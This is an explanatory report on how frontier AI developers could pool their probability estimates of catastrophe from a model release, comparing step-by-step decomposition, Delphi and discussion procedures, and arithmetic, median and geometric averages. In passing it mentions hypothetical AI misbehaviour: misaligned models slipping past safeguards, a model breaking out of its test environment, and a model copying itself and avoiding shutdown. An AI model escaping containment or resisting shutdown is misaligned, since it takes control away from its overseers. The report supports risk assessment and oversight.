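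The difference is the covariance of the two answers, which measures whether developers who give a high number for one step also tend to give a high number for the other. Write each developer's first answer p as the group's mean plus a deviation a, and its second answer q as the mean plus a deviation b. Multiplying them out gives four terms:

pq = mean(p)mean(q) + mean(p)b + mean(q)a + ab

The deviations average to zero across developers, so the two middle terms vanish when the group takes the mean. What remains is

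mean(pq) = mean(p)mean(q) + cov(p,q)

where cov(p,q) is the mean of ab. In the first case, the deviations are 0.24 and −0.24 for A, and the reverse for B, so the covariance is −0.0576. Subtracting 0.0576 from 0.0676 gives 0.01. In the second case, the covariance is +0.0576, and the total is 0.1252.

Taking the geometric mean of the raw probabilities removes the discrepancy. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 0.02 is 0.1, so multiplying the pooled steps gives 1% in both cases, as does pooling the overall figures. But the method achieves this by giving the same result for two developers who both say 1% as for two who say 25% and 0.04%. It also treats catastrophe and safety unequally. For misalignment, it gives 10% for "yes" and 70% for "no", which do not add up to 100%. The geometric pool, which averages log-odds, gives probabilities that do add up to 100% but brings back a small discrepancy. In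 the first case, it gives 1.6% from the steps and 1% from the overall figures.

### When developers know different steps best

The 6.8% is also the average of four possible views. Two are A's and B's own. The third combines A's number for misalignment with B's for safeguards, which gives 25%, and the fourth combines B's number for misalignment with A's for safeguards, which gives 0.04%. Averaging the steps therefore counts two views that neither developer holds.

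Sometimes it should. A developer that has let outsiders attack its monitoring, as Anthropic did with METR, may know much more than its rivals about how safeguards fail. Another may have studied how its training methods produce misaligned models. If A is the better judge of misalignment and B is the better judge of safeguards, the right answer is 25%, and the two happened to agree on 1% because each underestimated the step it knew less about. Collecting their estimates for each step shows the group what to investigate, which pooling only the overall figures would have hidden.

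The case for pooling overall probabilities is that each developer's estimates for the steps depend on each other. A thinks misalignment is common and may be picturing clumsy models that are easy to catch. B thinks it is rare, so B may be picturing an unusually subtle kind that would get past any safeguard. Combining A's high probability of misalignment with B's high probability that it goes undetected would then describe a danger that neither developer has reason to expect.

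Keeping the answers together also makes statistical sense. Suppose the group gives A and B an even chance of having the right overall picture. If the model then turned out to be misaligned, that would favour A, who had given it a 50% chance, over B, who had given it 2%. A's weight would rise from a half to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.02), or about 96%. For the second step, the group should therefore rely almost entirely on A's estimate of the safeguards, which brings the pooled chance of failure down to 3.8%. Multiplying this by 26% gives 1%, the same as pooling the overall figures.

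The choice between the methods depends on whether a developer who is right about one step is more likely to be right about the next. If so, the group should pool overall probabilities. If developers have separate areas of expertise, it should pool the estimates for each step and give more weight to whoever knows that step best.

### Does multiplying steps make risks look too small?

Some critics distrust decomposition even when only one person is estimating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each and multiplied these to get about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four. At 50% each, the remaining two gave him a 25% chance of the nomination, but the chance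 implied by prediction markets was 74%.

Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages happened, though a candidate who has won four rounds is probably stronger than he looked at the start. They forget routes that skip a stage. And they prefer moderate probabilities, which give a tiny result when multiplied. Someone who never goes above 90% for any stage can't give a ten-stage event more than a 35% chance, however likely it is.

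Multiplying the probabilities still gives an exact answer if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter remembered the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, using it all the time. That is only a recollection, but it suggests that skilled people can avoid the mistakes.

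*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that splitting a risk into alternative routes can cause the opposite error, overestimating the risk. If someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and cautiously gives each a 5% chance, the chance of at least one comes to 40%. If the 18 risks in the survey of 272 experts were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%. That figure is meaningless because the categories overlap, but a developer combining a list of dangers could easily make the same mistake.

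If all five developers use the same list of steps and all give answers that are too moderate, they share a bias, whether the group pools the probabilities of the steps or the products of those probabilities. The questionnaire should therefore include a line for catastrophe by any route not on the list.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay entered in a contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, uses real survey answers to show how much the order of pooling and multiplying can matter. It adopts a six-step model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which runs from strong incentives to build powerful AI, through the difficulty of aligning it, to the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the judgement that this would be an existential catastrophe. The essay surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. It asked them for the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and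 for the overall probability that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence.

The author then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each one took a randomly chosen respondent's answer for the first step, another random answer for the second and so on, and multiplied them. The geometric pool of these forecasts was 1.6%, the essay's headline figure. The essay and the discussion beneath its forum version contain several other ways of pooling the same survey:

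| Method | Pooled risk |
|---|---|
| Ask for the overall probability, average the log-odds | 23.2% |
| Average the log-odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Take the mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own steps, then average the log-odds | 2.3% |
| Multiply randomly mixed steps, then average the log-odds | 1.6% |

The essay attributes the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to overlooked uncertainty. It argues that low answers compound when multiplied and high ones can't make up for them, since even a step given 100% leaves the product unchanged. But much of the fall comes from averaging the log-odds after multiplying the steps instead of before. If two people give 99% and 10% for a step, averaging their log-odds gives 77%, because 99% is much further from even odds than 10% is. Once six steps have been multiplied, most of the products are small, and the lowest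 ones pull the average down. With plain means, the order hardly matters. The mean of the 5,000 artificial forecasts was 9.65%, almost the same as the product of the mean steps.

The 1.6% can't be the probability of catastrophe if the artificial forecasts represent possible worlds, as the essay suggests. One commenter noted that 7.6% of the forecasts put the risk above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability. The author also reports that almost every respondent thought the risk was above 1.6%. The figure depends heavily on a few extreme answers, and it rose to about 7% when the author removed them.

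Random mixing also breaks the links between each respondent's answers to different steps, and the essay describes its method as very fragile when steps are correlated. They seem to have been correlated, because multiplying each respondent's own answers gave a higher pooled figure than the random mixtures, and very low answers tended to come from the same people. If high answers clustered too, the covariance was positive and the mean of the respondents' own products would be above 9.7%.

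The gap between 23.2% and 2.3% is the most striking because both figures come from the same people and the same kind of average. Many respondents evidently gave probabilities for the steps that didn't multiply to the overall risk they stated. They may have made the mistakes Yudkowsky describes when estimating the steps, given careless overall figures or had in mind routes the steps don't cover. Superforecasters working for Good Judgment showed a smaller gap when they assessed Carlsmith's model in 2023. Their pooled overall estimate was 1%, but multiplying their median answers for the steps gives about 0.2%.

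The essay argues more persuasively that estimating each step can show where people disagree. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave a 76% chance that misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity once it had the power to do a lot of damage, against 57% for the whole group. Replacing the group's 57% with the experts' 76% would raise the group's overall probability from 18.7% to about 25%, more than half the way to the experts' 29.6%, so anyone trying to settle the disagreement would know to start with whether people could contain such an AI.

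### Collecting both

Developers can get the benefits of both methods by giving an overall probability first and then a conditional probability for each step. Before any pooling, each developer should multiply its step probabilities and compare the product with its overall figure, to catch mistakes that averaging cannot correct. If the two differ widely, the developer should revise one of them or explain the difference, for example by naming another route to catastrophe.

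The group can then calculate both the pooled overall figure and the product of the pooled steps, using the same kind of average for each. The pooled overall figure is the better default because it keeps each developer's reasoning intact. But if there is a large gap between the two results, the group should publish it alongside the estimate. The gap matters most when the results fall on opposite sides of the group's limit. With a limit of 5%, the release would go ahead under the overall figure of 1% that A and B agree on, but not under the 6.8% from their pooled steps.

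They should then wait and compare evidence, since they can still release the model later but can't take it back. A developer that admits its safeguards would probably fail does tell rivals, and perhaps attackers, where it is weak. But A and B would only need to settle whether A has good reason to expect misalignment and whether B has good reason to doubt the safeguards. If both do, the risk is 25%, and even the higher of the two pooled figures was far too low.

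## Collecting the estimates: discussion, formula or both

Once the developers have agreed on their questions, they can answer separately and combine the answers with a formula, talk until they agree on a number, or use a mix of both. Talking takes longer and reveals more to rivals, so it is worth doing only if it improves the pooled estimate. In most experiments discussion has improved estimates only slightly, and people who argued about AI risk for months barely changed their minds.

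### The three procedures

If the group uses only a formula, each developer sends its estimate to a coordinator without seeing the others'. The coordinator calculates the mean, the median or whatever other summary the group chose beforehand. Nobody has to give reasons, and the method always produces a number.

In an open discussion, the developers share their views until they all accept one number. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which health economists can use when they lack data, is a more structured version. As *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* describes it, experts first make their own judgements and then discuss why they differ until they reach a consensus, so the group has no estimate if they never agree.

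The best-known mixed procedure is the Delphi method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century. Participants don't meet. Each privately sends an estimate and the reasons for it to a coordinator, who shows everyone the answers without names. Everyone then answers again. After two or more rounds, the coordinator combines the final answers with a formula.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a newer variant that adds discussion. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants proposed emerging issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them privately again, and the organisers combined the second scores. The group tried to agree on what the terms meant but not on the scores, which stayed anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by people who developed and used the protocol,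 reports that it has helped groups accurately predict which research findings will replicate.

### What discussion can add, and how it goes wrong

Discussion is most useful when one party knows something the others don't. Suppose D's estimate of 10% is based on a test that only D has run, in which a model broke out of its test environment. Taking the mean lets this evidence affect only D's fifth of the result. If D described the test, the other four could take it into account.

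Exchanging reasons also exposes misread questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, one expert wondered in a comment whether "harm" meant all the harm involving AI (absolute risk) or only the harm beyond what would happen without it (marginal risk). A formula would have averaged answers to the two readings without anyone noticing. The comments on a question about the welfare of AI systems showed that experts had understood it so differently that the researchers left the ratings out of their main charts.

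The drawbacks of discussion come from hearing other people's opinions too early or too forcefully. People tend to anchor on the first number they hear, so if A opens the meeting with 0.1%, others may give lower figures than they had planned. They may also defer to the company with the highest status, which might be the one with the best model rather than the one that best understands its dangers. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, warned that a group under pressure to conform can come to care more about reaching agreement than about what it agrees on.

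Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, partly because a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If each of five people has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all five know comes up 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time, even though the others need to hear it.

In an early experiment, the benefits and drawbacks of discussion nearly cancelled out. In 1938 the psychologist Robert Thorndike had people answer questions alone and then in groups. *Group deliberation*, which summarises the results, reports that discussion led to the right answer 79% of the time when most members started out right, and 44% of the time when most started out wrong. Overall, the groups were right 66% of the time, against 62% for a majority vote without discussion. For every 100 questions, discussion corrected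 about 17 wrong majorities and overturned about 13 right ones.

### Experiments comparing discussion with formulas

Seaver tested the procedures on probability estimates. He recruited ten groups of four, mostly graduate students who knew each other, and gave each group 100 two-choice general-knowledge questions. For every question, each person chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. The groups answered 20 questions with no interaction and 20 under each of four other procedures: Delphi, a spoken exchange of estimates and reasons without open discussion, an open discussion followed by new private estimates, and discussion to a consensus.

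He scored the probabilities on a scale where 1 is perfect and always saying 50% gets 0.5. Before any interaction, individuals averaged 0.494, so they would have done slightly better by always saying 50%. The mean of each group's four estimates scored 0.562. The table shows how much interaction then added.

| Procedure | Score of the mean afterwards | Fall in the spread of estimates |
|---|---|---|
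| Delphi | 0.573 | 25% |
| Exchange of estimates and reasons | 0.565 | 26% |
| Open discussion, then private estimates | 0.599 | 27% |
| Discussion to a consensus | 0.572 | 53% |

Averaging had therefore improved the score by 0.068, and interaction improved it by another 0.015 on average. Neither the improvement from interaction nor the differences between the procedures were statistically significant. The consensus groups' agreed numbers scored 0.556, slightly lower than the mean of their members' own final estimates scored. The geometric pool's score fell from 0.570 to 0.557 after interaction, so even the direction of the effect depended on the formula.

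Interaction had a clearer effect on confidence. In a second session, the correct answers were percentages, and people assigned probabilities to a range of possible values. The middle half of a well-calibrated distribution contains the truth half the time. The middle half of the groups' averaged distributions contained it 52% of the time before interaction and 34% afterwards. Individuals' best guesses got somewhat closer to the truth, but their confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

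Seaver's data also suggest how this happened. When all four members had chosen the same answer, 58% of their estimates became more extreme after they learned that they agreed, even though their agreement was weak evidence because they had little independent information. When one person disagreed with the other three, the dissenter switched 68% of the time if less confident than the others, but only 20% of the time if more confident. Confidence was evidently persuasive in itself, which is worrying in a procedure meant to correct optimism.

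Two of the three earlier experiments that Seaver reviews similarly found little or no difference between the procedures. Gough used general-knowledge questions, and Fischer had people predict students' grades. In the third, Gustafson and colleagues asked how much more likely a person of a given height was to be male than female, and found that discussion followed by private estimates worked best and Delphi worst. Fischer attributed this to their measuring errors in ratios, since a large difference between ratios can be a tiny difference between probabilities. But for catastrophic risks the ratios matter, because the difference between 0.1% and 1% could decide whether a release is acceptable.

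These results make a formula without discussion a strong starting point, but they probably understate what discussion could do for AI developers. Students answering trivia questions have little to tell each other, while each developer has test results that its rivals have never seen. Seaver noted this limit and also found that 39 of his 40 participants would rather use a procedure with open discussion for a real decision. Companies might likewise be more willing to accept a combined estimate after a chance to argue about it.

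### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest attempt to settle disagreements about AI risk by debate. It brought together 169 people to estimate the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other threats. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A companion post by Hadshar reverses the two figures, but its table lists 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI, so Williams's version must be right.

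Participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and arguments in teams. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, so for long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, teams would write explanations meant to persuade others to change their views.

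*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) asks why forecasters who had a reason to persuade each other had not converged after exchanging millions of words. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

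The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about more than when powerful AI would arrive. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, participants estimated the extinction risk by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour exists by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, so the experts' figure was still six times as high.

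Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for confirming evidence when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Some participants gave simpler explanations, saying that they were tired by the time superforecasters and experts started debating each other, that nobody required them to keep posting, and that comment threads were a poor way to examine such complicated disagreements. The two sides later proved almost equally accurate on short-run questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so neither could point to a better record.

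### What 22 people disagreed about

The Forecasting Research Institute removed some of these obstacles in its smaller collaboration between worried specialists and sceptics, which ran in April and May 2023. It ended with the estimates of 20% and 0.12% mentioned earlier. Each side had 11 people, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants read, wrote and talked for eight weeks, partly by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

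The worried group's median started at 25% and the sceptics' at 0.10%, and the gap narrowed by about a fifth. The narrowing wasn't all due to persuasion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, and the median estimate of its chance of arriving by 2100 was about 90% in both. The project looked for "cruxes", questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning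 the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

An example from the Institute shows why even a good crux has so little expected effect. Someone who puts the risk at 25% might see a 20% chance of reassuring news that would lower their estimate sharply, to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of news that would raise it only slightly, to 29.7%.

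The groups differed more about timing and how the world works. The worried group gave a 40% chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

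Both projects relied on AI systems far weaker than today's, so their estimates are dated. They still suggest that argument alone is unlikely to bring developers to agreement, and that a group that waits for agreement may never produce a joint number. But the participants were mostly interpreting the same public evidence about the distant future. Developers that exchange unpublished test results about a particular model would be giving each other new evidence.

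### The Delphi study of 2025

More recent evidence comes from the Delphi study of AI risks, which held three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and nine worked at frontier AI companies. For each type of risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Before later rounds, the researchers showed them charts of everyone's answers, anonymous comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

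The paper doesn't report how far the answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell whether seeing other people's reasons changed anyone's mind. The survey also pre-filled each expert's previous answers, which saved time but made it easier to keep an answer than to reconsider it. The researchers have published their data, so others could look into this.

In the final results, experts still disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and the researchers conclude that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. They suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they differ, might do better. The results from the 22 participants suggest that it is unlikely to bring the estimates closer together, though it did produce a much clearer account of why they differed.

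### A procedure for developers that cannot disclose everything

A mixed procedure suits developers best, as long as they spend the discussion on evidence that only one of them has. The coordinator first clears up any differences in how the developers read the question. Each developer then privately records its overall estimate and its estimates for the steps. Within a company, staff should also write down their own estimates before they hear the chief executive's.

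Next, the developers exchange reasons. They can freely share their interpretations of published research and the assumptions behind their estimates. They can also usually say what kind of test they ran without giving details that would help attackers or competitors. For the most sensitive results, a developer could report only how strong the evidence is, using Bayes' rule in its odds form:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

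The strength of a result is the probability of seeing it if the release would end in catastrophe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the release would not. Suppose D reports that the result of its secret test has a strength of 4. B multiplies its odds of catastrophe by 4, from 1/99 to 4/99, which raises its estimate from 1% to 3.9%. In the same way, A's estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, C's from 3% to 11% and E's from 20% to 50%. D's stays at 10% because it already reflects the test. The mean of the five estimates rises from 6.8% to 15.1%, though D has revealed nothing about how the test worked.

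This works only if the evidence is new to the others. If E had already run a similar test and included the result in its estimate, E should stay at 20%, and the mean would be 9.1%. The developers therefore need to know roughly what each test measured. They also need reason to believe the reported strength of the evidence, which a company could exaggerate or play down. An outside evaluator could check it if given access to confidential material on terms like those METR negotiated.

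Delphi would show everyone the others' first estimates at this stage, but there is a case for hiding them until the second estimates are in, so that the developers respond to evidence instead of anchoring on numbers. The coordinator, who can see the numbers, could still direct the conversation to the step where they differ most. Hiding who supplied the evidence is harder to justify. Seaver pointed out that Delphi hides who said what, which can be useful to know when some developers understand a step better than others. With only five developers in the group, each could probably guess the source anyway.

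Finally, each developer privately gives a second estimate, and the coordinator applies the formula the group chose at the start. If the developers chose the formula after seeing the numbers, they could pick whichever average gave the answer they wanted.

The coordinator should permanently keep the first estimates and pool them separately from the estimates made after discussion. They are the only record of how much the developers disagreed when they were thinking independently. Disagreement in Seaver's consensus groups fell by about half with almost no gain in accuracy, so close agreement after discussion is not, on its own, strong evidence of accuracy. If the first pooled estimate is above the group's limit and the second is below it, the group should hold off on the release unless someone can name the evidence that made the difference.

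A record also makes manipulation easier to spot. With a limit of 5% and a mean of 6.8%, D could get the release approved by cutting its own estimate from 10% to 0.8%, if it knew the other four numbers. D might have learned something that justified so large a change, but it would have to explain what, because its first estimate is on file. Developers that don't trust the coordinator can each publish a cryptographic hash beforehand, a short code computed from the estimate and some random text. Others can't work out the estimate from the code, but they can use it later to check whether anyone has altered the record.

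## Choosing an average: probabilities, odds or the median

The developers have to agree on a formula for combining their estimates before they see each other's numbers. The three usual formulas give the five developers a pooled risk of 6.8%, 3% or 2.4%. The highest is nearly three times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of formula rather than from evidence about AI.

### The three formulas

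The arithmetic pool is the sum of the estimates divided by their number:

(0.1% + 1% + 3% + 10% + 20%) / 5 = 6.8%

The median is the middle estimate, here C's 3%. With an even number of estimates, it is the mean of the middle two.

For the geometric pool, the coordinator multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root (n being the number of estimates) and turns the result back into a probability:

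pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The five developers' odds are 1/999, 1/99, 3/97, 1/9 and 1/4. The fifth root of their product is 0.0244, or about 1 to 41, which is a probability of 2.4%. Averaging the log-odds gives the same answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining forecasts, suggests this may be the most natural way to think of the formula.

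When every estimate is below 50%, the geometric pool is never higher than the arithmetic pool, so for small risks, choosing between them is partly a choice about how cautious to be. The table shows how each average responds when one developer changes its answer or leaves.

| Change | Arithmetic pool | Median | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 3% | 2.4% |
| A says 0.001% instead of 0.1% | 6.8% | 3% | 1.0% |
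| A says 0% | 6.8% | 3% | 0% |
| E says 50% instead of 20% | 12.8% | 3% | 3.1% |
| C withdraws | 7.8% | 5.5% | 2.3% |

A's 0.1% contributes only 0.02 percentage points to the arithmetic pool, so A can't lower the result by more than that. In the geometric pool, dividing A's estimate by 100 divides the pooled odds by the fifth root of 100, or about 2.5.

High estimates have the opposite effect. If E has no idea and answers 50%, the arithmetic pool nearly doubles, while the geometric pool rises by less than a percentage point. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting systems, describes a similar problem. If one of five runs fails and the system records 50% in its place, a forecast of about 95% drops by about nine points under the arithmetic pool and about four under the geometric pool.

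The median stays at 3% as long as C's estimate is the middle one, even if D and E both say 90%. But on such a small panel the median depends heavily on who takes part, and it rises to 5.5% if C withdraws.

If one developer says 0%, the product of the odds is zero, so the geometric pool is 0% even if the other four developers say 99%. If one developer says 0% and another says 100%, the formula has no answer. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), a survey of the theory, therefore allows only non-zero probabilities in the geometric pool. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which combines forecasts from AI models, instead sets the result to 0% if any forecast is 0% and none is 100%, and to 50% if both appear.

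For catastrophic risks, the coordinator should refuse zeros, since no developer could justify one. If the coordinator instead replaces a zero with a tiny number, the choice of number affects the result. Entering one in a million for A gives a geometric pool of 0.6%, while entering one in a billion gives 0.15%.

### The case for the geometric pool

Suppose D knows little about a model and estimates the risk at 10%, while A has examined it closely and estimates 0.1%. The mean of their estimates is 5.05%. If A had stronger evidence that justified 0.01%, the mean would barely change, to 5.005%, but the geometric pool would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

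A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong essay that argues for averaging probabilities, tested this idea in a simulation. The simulated forecasters all watched the same evidence accumulate, but each stopped at a random moment. Those who stopped later knew more and tended to give more extreme estimates. Averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

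The geometric pool also works well when disagreement is random noise in log-odds. Suppose the true risk is 3% and each developer's log-odds are off by a random amount, with the same spread as the five estimates. As more developers join, the errors cancel and the geometric pool approaches 3%. The arithmetic pool approaches about 11%, because an upward error in log-odds adds far more percentage points than an equal downward error removes.

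The earlier comparison of decision rules measured developers' errors in log-odds when it applied the model to risk estimates, so its 1.3% error rate for the mean is the geometric pool's error rate. With the same errors and a 2% limit, the arithmetic pool would wrongly allow a release with a 15% risk less than 1.2% of the time, but it would wrongly block a release with a 0.2% risk at least 18% of the time.

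Another argument concerns whether a pooling rule is "externally Bayesian", meaning that updating on shared evidence gives the same result before pooling as after it. Suppose all five developers see a newly published test result and agree that it is strong enough evidence of catastrophe for each to multiply its odds by 4.

| Rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 8.9% | 8.9% |
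| Median | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Arithmetic pool | 19.2% | 22.6% |

The geometric pool passes because multiplying each of the five odds by 4 multiplies the fifth root of their product by 4. The median passes when the number of developers is odd, because the update leaves the same developer in the middle. The arithmetic pool fails, and Dietrich and List point out that this makes manipulation possible. A developer that wanted the release to go ahead would publish the bad result before the group pooled its estimates, because the pooled risk would then be 19.2% instead of 22.6%.

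Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, find external Bayesianity a compelling requirement. But the requirement assumes that the new evidence reveals nothing about the developers themselves. E expected trouble more than A did, so a bad result should make the group trust E a little more. If the group reweights the developers by how likely each had thought the result, the arithmetic pool gives 22.6% whether the group pools the estimates before or after updating them.

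Dietrich and List also limit the argument to people who have the same information. When people have private information, any average of their estimates can be wrong. Suppose three players each hold one of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two look at their own cards and each give the third player a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, because a player with the king would have said 0%, so the third player is certain to win. Yet any average of the two estimates is 50%.

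### The case for the arithmetic pool

Suppose that each developer has its own theory of what could go wrong, that exactly one theory is right, and that nobody knows which. Each developer then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall risk is the mean of the five estimates, 6.8%. Lowering A's estimate to 0.001% barely changes this, because there was already almost no risk if A was right. The one-in-five chance that E is right contributes four of the 6.8 percentage points.

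Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, confirmed this in simulations. In one of their examples, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means one city of that name and an 80% chance if the speaker means the other. If the two readings are equally likely, the right answer is 55%.

Tammet and colleagues measured performance by how fast a gambler's money would grow, in bits, where one bit means doubling it. With estimates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the arithmetic pool earned 0.060 bits per bet and the geometric pool 0.058. The choice between them hardly mattered over the whole range, but it matters much more for estimates as small and as far apart as the developers'. They also found that the geometric pool is exactly right when two sources have independent evidence and each reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence justifies.

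The arithmetic pool also keeps probabilities consistent with each other. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The odds for each event are 1/1, 1/3 and 1/3. Their geometric mean is 0.48, which gives a probability of 32.5%, so the three pooled probabilities add up to only 97.4%. The arithmetic pool gives each event 33.3%, which adds up to 100%. The median does worst, giving each event 25%, or 75% in total.

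One possible fix is to scale the results so that they add up to 100%, which is how *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* defines the geometric pool for a list of outcomes. But the pooled probability of one event then depends on which other outcomes are on the list. It is 32.5% if the group asks only about that event, and 33.3% if it asks about all three.

This problem can be much larger for small risks. Suppose one developer gives a 1% chance of catastrophe through misuse and a 10% chance through loss of control, while another gives the same figures the other way round. If only one of these can happen, both developers put the total risk at 11%. Pooling the list geometrically gives 3.3% for each, even after scaling, and a total of 6.6%. The arithmetic pool gives 5.5% for each and 11% in total. A group that uses the geometric pool should therefore apply it directly to the overall risk.

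Dietrich and List report a theorem that explains why the arithmetic pool does well here. Suppose there are more than two possible outcomes, and a group wants each event's pooled probability to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. If the group also wants to keep any opinion that all its members share, it must use an arithmetic average with fixed weights. Nobody can then change one event's pooled probability by adding other events to the list.

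With either average, the combined risk depends on whether the developers pool their estimates for each year or for the whole period. Suppose two developers put the yearly risk at 0.1% and 10%. The mean is 5.05%, which compounds to a 40% risk over ten years. But their own estimates compound to 1% and 65%, and the mean of those is 33%. The results differ because each safe year is evidence for the lower estimate, and using 5.05% every year ignores that. The geometric pool gives a ten-year risk of 10% from the yearly estimates and 12% from the ten-year ones. The developers should therefore pool their estimates for the whole period that matters to the decision.

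### Extreme estimates and expected losses

The arithmetic pool limits how much one overconfident developer can lower the result. With five developers, it cannot fall below a fifth of the highest estimate, or 4% in the example. The geometric pool has no such minimum, so if the limit for a release were 2%, A could bring the pool under it by cutting its own estimate from 0.1% to 0.04%. Nobody could tell from a record of past forecasts which of those two estimates was better.

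The geometric pool's sensitivity is useful if extreme estimates come from better information, but they don't always. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts predicting the exact sequence of 20 coin tosses. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert claims special knowledge, even though the first gives that sequence the more extreme probability. Similarly, if comparable releases normally have about a 0.1% chance of disaster, A may have learned nothing unusual, while E may have found something alarming.

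A reader of the essay offered a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in 10. The arithmetic pool is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. A reply applies the same ten numbers to a different case. Nine people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, using only the sequence's length. The tenth looks the sequence up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Someone who sees only the ten numbers can't tell which case applies.

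The essay also argues that probabilities are the right scale for decisions, because expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units and a release would bring a gain of 40. The arithmetic pool gives an expected loss of 68 and the geometric pool gives 24, so the release is worthwhile only under the geometric pool.

This argument partly repeats the earlier one for the arithmetic pool. Expected loss is proportional to the group's probability, however the group arrived at it, so the formula doesn't show how to get one probability from five. Averaging the five developers' expected losses makes sense if one of them is right and nobody knows which, but that assumption already favoured the arithmetic pool.

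### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Forecasting researchers usually compare averages with one of two scores, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score, in the form used here, is the negative logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual outcome.

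Each score has a matching average. Suppose two forecasters say 10% and 50%, and someone wants to do better than picking one of them at random. Under the Brier score, the arithmetic pool of 30% improves on the random pick by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and this is the largest improvement any answer can guarantee. Under the log score, the geometric pool of 25% guarantees the largest improvement, which is 0.11.

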